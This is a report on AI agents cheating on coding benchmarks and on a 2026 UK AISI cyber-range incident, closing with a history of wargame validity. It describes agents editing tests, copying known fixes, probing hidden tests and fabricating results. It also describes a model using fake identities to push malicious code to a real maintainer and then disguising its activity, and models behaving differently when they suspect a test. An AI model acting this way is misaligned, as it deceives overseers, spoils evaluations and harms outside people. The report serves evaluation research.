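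Cursor had a commercial interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the finding more credible. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than Opus 4.8, so exploits have not grown uniformly across companies. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from their official copies, but Cursor was using older copies.

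*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post on a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar drop of 21.48 points for GLM-5.2 after the repair closed the leaks. It adds that copying a fix takes far less computation than working one out, so the leaks also make agents appear to need less computation than they do. Another repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October.

Models may search for the answer to a task even when it has been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times per task. The models had no network connection, and the repository's history held no later changes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The models usually began with an honest attempt, and when it stalled they searched the repository's history, then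 its internal storage and finally the rest of the disk.

Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. If so, these models would need retraining as well as a sealed repository. The explanation is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models. Models could also have learned from human writing that old bugs in public projects have public fixes.

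Gui's most severe category may also include some honest work. It covers searches through installed libraries and packages, but one of the 20 tasks was about a package's dependencies and another was about a failure to link a library. A human engineer might well check what was installed before fixing either problem.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Deciding whether an agent cheated usually requires reading its log and judging what it was trying to do. Zhong and colleagues mostly avoided this by making the tasks impossible. They had a language model change the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, an added test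 contradicts an existing one, so no normal program can pass both.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to modify them, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty change against each altered SWE-bench task and discarded any task that either one passed, which left 349 tasks in each version. An agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes, and the ideal score is zero.

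GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

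A pass on the conflicting version is almost certain to be an exploit. An honest mistake is more likely on the one-off version, because an agent may take the altered test for the real requirement. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was told to replace a program's outdated option names with new ones, but the altered test required the outdated names. The agent passed the test by going against its instructions, and explained that it was preserving compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was a pretext or a misunderstanding.

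ImpossibleBench also found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas Gui's models searched for answers mostly on hard tasks. The two results are compatible. An agent in Gui's experiment could solve an easy task honestly and had no reason to look for the answer. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution passes even if the original task was easy, and an agent that understands the code quickly has more of its limited turns left to find a way around the test.

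### Instructions and restrictions that reduced exploits

ImpossibleBench also provides some of the best figures on remedies, because it changed one feature of the set-up at a time. The rates below are for conflicting tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
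| Strict instructions in place of looser ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions in place of looser ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission in place of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The loose instructions forbade changing the tests. The strict ones also told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test and not to tailor its code to pass that test. The strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but had little effect in large repositories, so a prompt that works in a simple evaluation may fail in a realistic one.

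The option to stop worked much better there. It let an agent that thought a test was wrong end the task by reporting the error, instead of being told again that its submission had failed and having to carry on. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models. Conversely, Cursor found that attempts to exploit its benchmarks rose when the prompt told models to keep working without stopping.

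Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against models that cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well against models that wrote code to recognise the tests.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access and, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, has rewritten vague rules. Under the new CVE-Bench prompt, for example, an agent fails if it crashes the server without using the intended vulnerability. CAISI gives no figures for how much these changes reduced cheating. Cutting off the internet may also make an agent look less able than it would be in a job, because working engineers consult documentation online.

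Monitoring catches less of the cheating on complicated work. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the logs, and the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

### Tests that reject correct work

These exploits all make scores too high, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that the benchmark's tests also made scores too low. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that the agent could not have known. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description.

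One test required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description did not contain that name. An agent that fixed the bug and named its function something else would fail.

An agent that remembers the original fix can pass tests that require details missing from the task description, such as a name. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2, its own model, passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of the option from the project's release notes. Tests that rejected correct fixes therefore gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models'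 exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Many tests were again too strict, but in 9.4% of all tasks the engineers judged the main fault to be tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

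These faults change what Cursor's result means. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the 87.1% that Opus 4.8 scored with full access must include at least 17 points from broken tasks. The model may have passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others by copying a fix, which would pass even a test that requires a name the model couldn't guess. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Cursor blocked the web, and some of that loss may have come from tasks where it now wrote a correct fix that failed the tests. The restricted score is better evidence of the model's ability, but it may be too low.

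### Three estimates for one model

By mid-2026, exploits were common enough to prevent METR from measuring a leading model. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

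METR normally counts runs that pass the tests without doing the task as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is longer than its tasks can measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable.

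To mark an exploit as a failure is to assume that the model could not have done the task honestly, and to count it as a success is to assume that it could. Cursor's experiment suggests that the truth often lies between, since Opus 4.8 could pass most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

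OpenAI acknowledged the behaviour in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a release. R&D World quotes the card as describing "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might only have learned to hide it.

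### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

An AI agent can pass good tests without cheating and still write a change that maintainers would reject. METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, review 296 changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI. They also reviewed some of the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

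The agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a change after comments, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may be different now.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet to be merged, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change receives a weighted score.

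Tests check the code's behaviour, other programs check whether the change touches only what it should, and a language model judges style. Because several solutions may be right, another language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, to show that they detect the bug. Before any agent attempts the task, its author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the official one to see whether the scorer wrongly rejects it. OpenAI had to find such scoring errors in SWE-bench Verified by auditing it after agents had been tested on it.

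Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of that first version. Cognition says FrontierCode's rate of false passes is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same post it applies the 81% to all misjudged solutions. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised benchmark gives zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, still grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them.

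Grading by a maintainer's standards fixes some problems but creates others. A language model that judges code may accept a plausible excuse, as Claude Opus 4 did when it reviewed the change that was supposedly made to preserve compatibility. An agent trained against such a judge could learn to write persuasive comments instead of better code. A model that adapts tests to fit a solution might also remove the part that would have exposed a bug. The check on the agent's own tests is also imperfect, because a test can fail on the old code merely by calling a function that did not exist yet.

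Maintainers' preferences can make the scorer too strict again. One FrontierCode task requires a new function for printing warnings. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly, which produces the same output. The maintainer made this a blocker because the output of the two methods could differ if somebody later changed the function. That is a sensible reason, but another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later. METR's four maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

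A maintainer also has to support the code for years after merging it, while the benchmark's score is final before any user has run the code.

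## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, in which the target was real

In July 2026, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test tried to get malicious code past a maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. The maintainers who wrote tasks for FrontierCode, by contrast, knew that AI agents would attempt them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into to retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do.

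### Nine runs out of 43

In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes first and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the simulated network got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and looked for a suitable project there. It chose one that belonged to a real person with no connection to the range. Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, and the change was never added to the project.

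AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. They found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among Mythos 5's 43, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

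The agent's task was only to retrieve the data, so harming an outsider carried no penalty, much as cheating a supplier carries none in Vending-Bench. But the attack was not an exploit in the sense used here, because it didn't earn the agent a good score. The maintainer had no link to the range, so taking over the project would probably not have led the agent to the data even if the maintainer had accepted the code.

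AISI had also made the task harder by mistake, because some of its instructions prohibited access to the network that an agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with this fault. The fault made the task resemble those in ImpossibleBench, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the fault can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also acted out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

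### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes how AISI replayed the attack without the internet. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model occasionally summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They corrected some misleading words, such as "personas" for the real people, then had models continue from the summary for up to 50 turns. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, invented the result of each action.

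The institute varied the number of further corrections in the summary, up to 16. Some removed weak evidence that the project was part of the exercise. Others were statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that it was outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would affect real people. One was that nothing in the range used the project's software, so the attack could not reach the data.

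The researchers tested ten models, running 25 replays per model at each even number of corrections from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. They counted a model as continuing if it attacked, tried to attack or prepared to attack.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. It continued the attack in all 25 replays even when the summary contained all 16 corrections. The researchers also questioned the model in the same situation instead of letting it continue. Once the summary contained about four corrections, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

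Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays. The explicit order worked far better than adding facts about the victim, but it was not reliable. With only 25 replays, the true rate of continuing could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. They point out that such an order would normally come from the user or the developer, not from the model's own notes. The notes also gave contradictory instructions, because they still listed the attack among the next steps.

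All these replays began partway through an attack, after Mythos 5 had created its GitHub account and posted a deceptive bug report. They therefore measure whether a model will stop an attack, which may be different from whether it will start one. In its summary of the October findings, XenoSpectrum writes that recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but models almost never stopped once they had begun.

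### Whether Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the exercise

The most forgiving explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the real people involved for invented ones. It was working on a hacking exercise, such exercises often include invented employees, and it described the maintainer as one in its notes. If this explanation is right, a clearer briefing should have prevented the attack.

The replays are strong evidence against it. The corrections supplied that clearer briefing, and the attacks continued. The corrections changed Mythos 5's answers, and the order not to attack usually changed its behaviour, so it had not simply overlooked the new text.

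Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they compared. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human developers have such files. Another was that an exercise must be solvable, so the only route the model had found must be the intended one. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that dates in 2026 showed the setting was invented, although it was released in June 2026.

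Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness alone is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the maintainer was real and readers can easily miss an invalid argument for a true conclusion.

Their better evidence comes from asking Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, a convenient belief that the evidence mostly went against. The researchers had Opus 5 read the results of Mythos 5's actions, but not its reasoning, and judge whether those results linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 judged that they pointed against a link in 18 of 25 replays, pointed neither way in six, and favoured a link in one.

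The forgiving explanation has some support, because the maintainer in the replays really was simulated. Opus 5 was writing the responses, and a model that noticed this would have been right to think it was harming nobody. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 9% of the replays that its results might be simulated, so this explanation can't account for attacks in all of them.

It is also unclear how much the model's answers reveal about what it was thinking as it worked, because a question about harm draws its attention to harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained some reasoning about harm to real people. In many of the others, the model may have had no view about whether the maintainer was real because it never considered the question. That would make the conduct reckless rather than knowing, but it would not mean that the model had mistaken a person for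 a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. An outside company had built the evaluations and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Those models had a much better excuse than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make clear that the setting was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged more of the possible harm.

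Together, the experiments suggest that pursuing the data led to the belief in a simulation more than the belief led to the pursuit. That makes the attacks harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning would probably have missed one of Anthropic's incidents, because Mythos 5 had described its actions as legitimate.

### How newer models behaved

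Most of the other models also continued the attack in some replays, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued it in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

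AISI also ran a broader test with 100 invented hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failures. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, as a share of runs, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
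| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into difficulties, so it might go further where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reached its token limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

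Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely got as far as delivering an attack in the 100 exercises, but both often continued one in the replays. Part of the difference is because preparation counted as well as delivery in the replays. The rest may be because the replays started with an attack already under way.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suggest, without being asked, that they were in an evaluation of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, though when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time.

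According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether better training or greater suspicion explains it. After reading the transcripts of the replays, they think suspicion partly explains why Opus 5.5 did not attack. The reasons in the table don't resolve this, because a model behaving well because it suspected a test would also say that an attack was out of scope.

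### Good conduct in a recognised test

Evaluation awareness is a problem for validity because a test is meant to show how a model behaves outside the test. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in a fraction s of its runs, and misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the rest. The test then measures a misbehavior rate of sa + (1 − s)b.

Suppose a hypothetical model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested, but misbehaves 60% of the time otherwise. An evaluator would record misbehavior in 58.8% of runs if the model suspected a test in 2% of them, but in only 2.4% if it suspected a test in 96%. In ordinary work, where it has no such suspicion, the model would misbehave 60% of the time in both cases.

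The second share is realistic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model can consider this possibility without believing it, and it may believe it and still behave as usual, which the LessWrong writer cheema calls "evaluation invariance". For a model with this property, a equals b, and the 96% would not distort the result.

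Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower but more relevant, because it measures whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. Awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The choice might have been to refrain from an attack, or only to mention that the task looked artificial.

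An evaluator could try to estimate b from only the runs without suspicion, but a highly suspicious model produces few of them. If the model were suspicious in 96% of runs, a test of 300 would include about 12 without suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 12, its true rate of misconduct without suspicion could still be above 20%. Those runs might also be unrepresentative, because the exercises that arouse the least suspicion may offer the least temptation.

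### Bad conduct in a recognised simulation

Misconduct in a test may not carry over to real projects either. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 exercises that the results it received were fabricated. It still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because they could not tell what it would have done to a real project.

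Astra's attacks were outside the scope set by its instructions, regardless of whether the target was real, so the result is good evidence that Astra does not reliably keep to its limits. It is much weaker evidence that Astra would knowingly harm a stranger.

As with the lies told in Vending-Bench, that distinction is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell a simulation from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, which was real work. In Anthropic's four incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation were acting on real systems. Such accidents seem to be rare, since Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But that search covered only Anthropic's own records and did not include the incident at AISI.

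Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's output describes the setting as simulated. Such misconduct is a reasonable warning that the model might do the same thing in earnest, but the 32% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real projects.

### Changing what a model believes

The corrections in AISI's replays and the edited transcript in Anthropic's study are the most direct attempts to change a model's belief about whether its actions have real consequences. Both involved hacking, and both had the same result for Mythos 5. They do not show how a model that is suspicious from the start would respond, because it might treat the corrections as part of the test.

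For that model, evaluators need a setting that looks real from the start. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish transcripts of the test from transcripts of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The paper still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Coding is also easier to imitate than a conversation with strangers on the internet, because the test can use real code.

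Anthropic has tried to manipulate the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic's researchers look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, even when it doesn't mention one, and study what happens when they suppress those signs. In principle, this lets them run the same exercise with and without suspicion and compare a with b directly. The comparison would be misleading if suppressing the suspicion also changed something else, such as the model's general caution.

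AISI's July runs involved a real victim, unlike all these experiments. However, they have no comparison group, because nobody ran the same exercise at the time with a simulated GitHub. AISI could run the simulated version now, but it cannot repeat the real one without putting another stranger at risk.

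## How wargamers find and correct faults in their games

Wargamers cannot fight a war to check whether a game was right, so over two centuries they have developed other ways of finding faults. Peter Perla, an American analyst who wrote *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), defined a game's validity as the extent to which it represents real problems rather than ones that exist only in the game. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists the ways each part of a game can fail, from its objectives and data to its umpires and final report.

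### Purpose, omissions and playtests

Designers start with the purpose of the game, because an omission that is harmless in one game can ruin another. A game about moving supplies may need only a crude model of air combat, but that model may be far too crude for a later game about air combat. Weuve and colleagues say designers often reuse models in this way. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* therefore tells designers to define the problem, the objectives and how the results will be used before they choose a model, even if the game's sponsor already has a favourite.

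The designers then write down what the game assumes and what it cannot do. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants them to record every design decision and the reason for it. NATO Allied Command Transformation adds that an analyst with no stake in the outcome should check the game for bias, since a sponsor can get the desired answer by making the enemy weak. Weuve and colleagues tell designers to look for faults such as a scenario that ends before the players' decisions have had their effects, as Lenat's battles in Traveller did.

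But designers can list only the omissions they know about. Weuve and colleagues describe NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy once used for training, which normally advanced in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. One officer noticed this and kept his radars off until the turns got shorter, then switched them on and shot at the missiles. The change in turn length gave him a warning that he would not have had on a real ship.

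Designers should catch such tricks in playtesting. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a trial by the design team, a test of the supporting systems, a full test exercise and finally a rehearsal, in which no new problem should appear. Very senior players seldom have time for a trial, so the ministry's laboratory tests their games with retired officers or other people who can represent them accurately (Bennett, 2019, *Successful Playtesting*).

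Most of this testing is meant to check that the game will run on the day. Bennett also mentions testing the rules and balance, but a tester who plays sensibly may never find an exploit. The advice for hobby designers is more useful here. *Chapter 16*, the playtesting chapter of an online guide to wargame design, tells designers to ask testers for problems, not praise, and to fix any strategy that has no counter. It also recommends blind playtesting, in which testers get the rulebook and no help. A designer worried about exploits could go further and reward testers for winning in ways that would be absurd in a real war.

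### Kriegsspiel and the choice between rules and umpires

The Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel began with detailed rules. Players moved blocks across a map, and the rules limited how far infantry and cavalry could march in a given time. Dice decided combat, but according to Military History Now's *Kriegsspiel* (2019), an umpire could rule on any throw that gave an unrealistic result. As play became more competitive, the procedures multiplied, and *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* reports that many players began to use and abuse the rules to win instead of studying war.

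Prussian officers complained about the rules too. According to the International Kriegsspiel Society, Jakob Meckel argued in 1873 that the rigid rules discouraged people from playing at all. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed a free version, in which umpires judged the result from experience. The umpires could announce the result outright, or set the odds and roll a die.

Under rigid rules, an exploit works every time and for everyone who finds it, until somebody rewrites the rules. But anyone can read the faulty rule and see what is wrong with it. In a free game, an umpire can refuse to let an absurd trick succeed. But the results then depend on the umpire's beliefs about war, and an umpire who thinks a new weapon is decisive will make it decisive in the game. Players may also learn to argue well instead of fighting well. Rank matters too. Slides by Mouat (2025), a British wargaming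 instructor, include "Senior Officer Present" in a list of adjudication methods.

Mixed adjudication keeps the tables but lets the umpire overrule them. This can block an exploit without hiding the rest of the rules. But an umpire may overrule only the results that hurt one side. Even an impartial umpire may replace extreme results with average ones, which the UK Ministry of Defence warns can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

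### The Japanese games before Midway

The most famous example of an umpire's veto comes from the Japanese navy. From 1 to 4 May 1942, its commanders met aboard the battleship Yamato to rehearse their attack on the American base at Midway. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the game and was its chief umpire. In the usual account, told in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire threw dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga stayed sunk at first but reappeared in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

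A month later, on the first day of the real battle, American dive bombers destroyed both of these carriers and a third, Soryu. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted nine hits on the three ships. The story is now a standard warning about commanders who refuse to hear bad news. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* gives a more damning version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the American admiral later did, and the umpire ruled it impossible.

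Rob Doane, the curator who wrote the museum's account, thinks Ugaki's ruling was sound. Bombers flying level at high altitude could not hit a fast warship that was turning to avoid them. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers, and every one missed. The nine real hits came from dive bombers from American carriers.

A rough calculation supports him. If attacks of that size scored more than three hits on average, and the bombs fell independently, they would miss completely less than 5% of the time. So if the attack in the game was similar to the real one, nine hits was far too many and even three was generous. The argument assumes that the game's aircraft were level bombers, but Marine dive bombers also flew from Midway during the battle.

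Doane suggests that Ugaki could reasonably have thought nine hits highly unlikely. That alone is a poor reason to overrule the dice, since unlikely things happen in battle. A better reason would be that the game gave level bombers the wrong odds. Nobody knows how the umpire converted the throw into hits. If the number of hits was the total on two ordinary dice, an average raid would have scored seven, and nine or more would have come up 28% of the time. If those odds were wrong, the remedy would have been to correct them for every such raid and throw again, but the account describes only Ugaki changing one result after he had seen it.

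Kaga's return, like the refloating of the American fleet in 2002, is easier to defend, because the next game covered a different operation and the players needed the ship. But the loss should have stayed on record.

This may not have happened as described. No records of the game survive, and Doane writes that the story depends on a single eyewitness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded Akagi's air group and published a book about the battle in 1951. In the book, the umpire who threw the dice is its co-author, Masatake Okumiya, so there may have been a second witness, though hardly an independent one. Fuchida was writing for Japanese readers who had lost faith in their wartime leaders, and he blamed those leaders. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender.

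Fuchida's account of the battle itself has a serious error. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that the Japanese aircraft were still in the hangars below deck when the dive bombers arrived. Fuchida had written that they were on deck, minutes from taking off. Yet Parshall and Tully have no higher opinion of the game than Fuchida had, and call it "four days of scripted silliness".

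Ugaki may therefore have been right about the bombers and still have run a bad game. Fuchida says that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings, and that every operation in the games, as far as the assault on Hawaii, went without difficulty. If that is true, the pattern is better evidence of bias than the one famous ruling. Whatever the number of hits, the American player had found the carriers and got bombers over them, so the planners could have asked what would happen if aircraft that bombed more accurately did the same.

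### Recording rulings and debriefing players

If Ugaki had written down his reason, historians could judge whether he was correcting a fault or protecting the plan. Modern handbooks require such a record. In an essay in *Wargame Pathologies*, Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College describes what American officers call a hand wave, in which an umpire lets something happen without checking that it is possible. For example, umpires might assume that a brigade of marines can collect its equipment from ships at sea, although nobody has shown that it can. Rubel accepts that games about future forces need such assumptions, but he wants umpires to list them so that analysts can discount any result that depends on them.

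Rubel also describes a complaint that led to a proper correction. The college was using RSAS, a computer simulation, to decide results in a large student game, and the American side's air commanders kept objecting to their results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave their aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Someone had entered that figure before the aircraft had infrared imaging and the pilots had night-vision goggles, and it had stayed the same through years of updates to the rest of the program.

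The air commanders, like Ugaki, disliked a result that hurt their own side. But the staff traced the result to a number they could check against real equipment and correct for all later games. The commanders noticed the fault because they knew what their aircraft could do.

Debriefing collects such complaints while players still remember them. Stephen Downes-Martin, another member of the college's staff, says as a rule of thumb that 90% of the data from a game is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone captures it at once. Rubel gives an example of what a written log would miss. In one large game, a single symbol on the commanders' shared map could stand for several enemy units, but nobody had told the commanders this. The umpires also fell behind in updating the map when units were destroyed, and the commanders stopped trusting it altogether. An analyst who didn't ask them why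 might have blamed the command system that the map was meant to represent.

Players can also be wrong about why they lost, and a general exchange of opinions is a poor debriefing. Weuve and colleagues recommend working out why players made each decision and how it led to the next event, much as a historian would.

### History, field trials and false lessons

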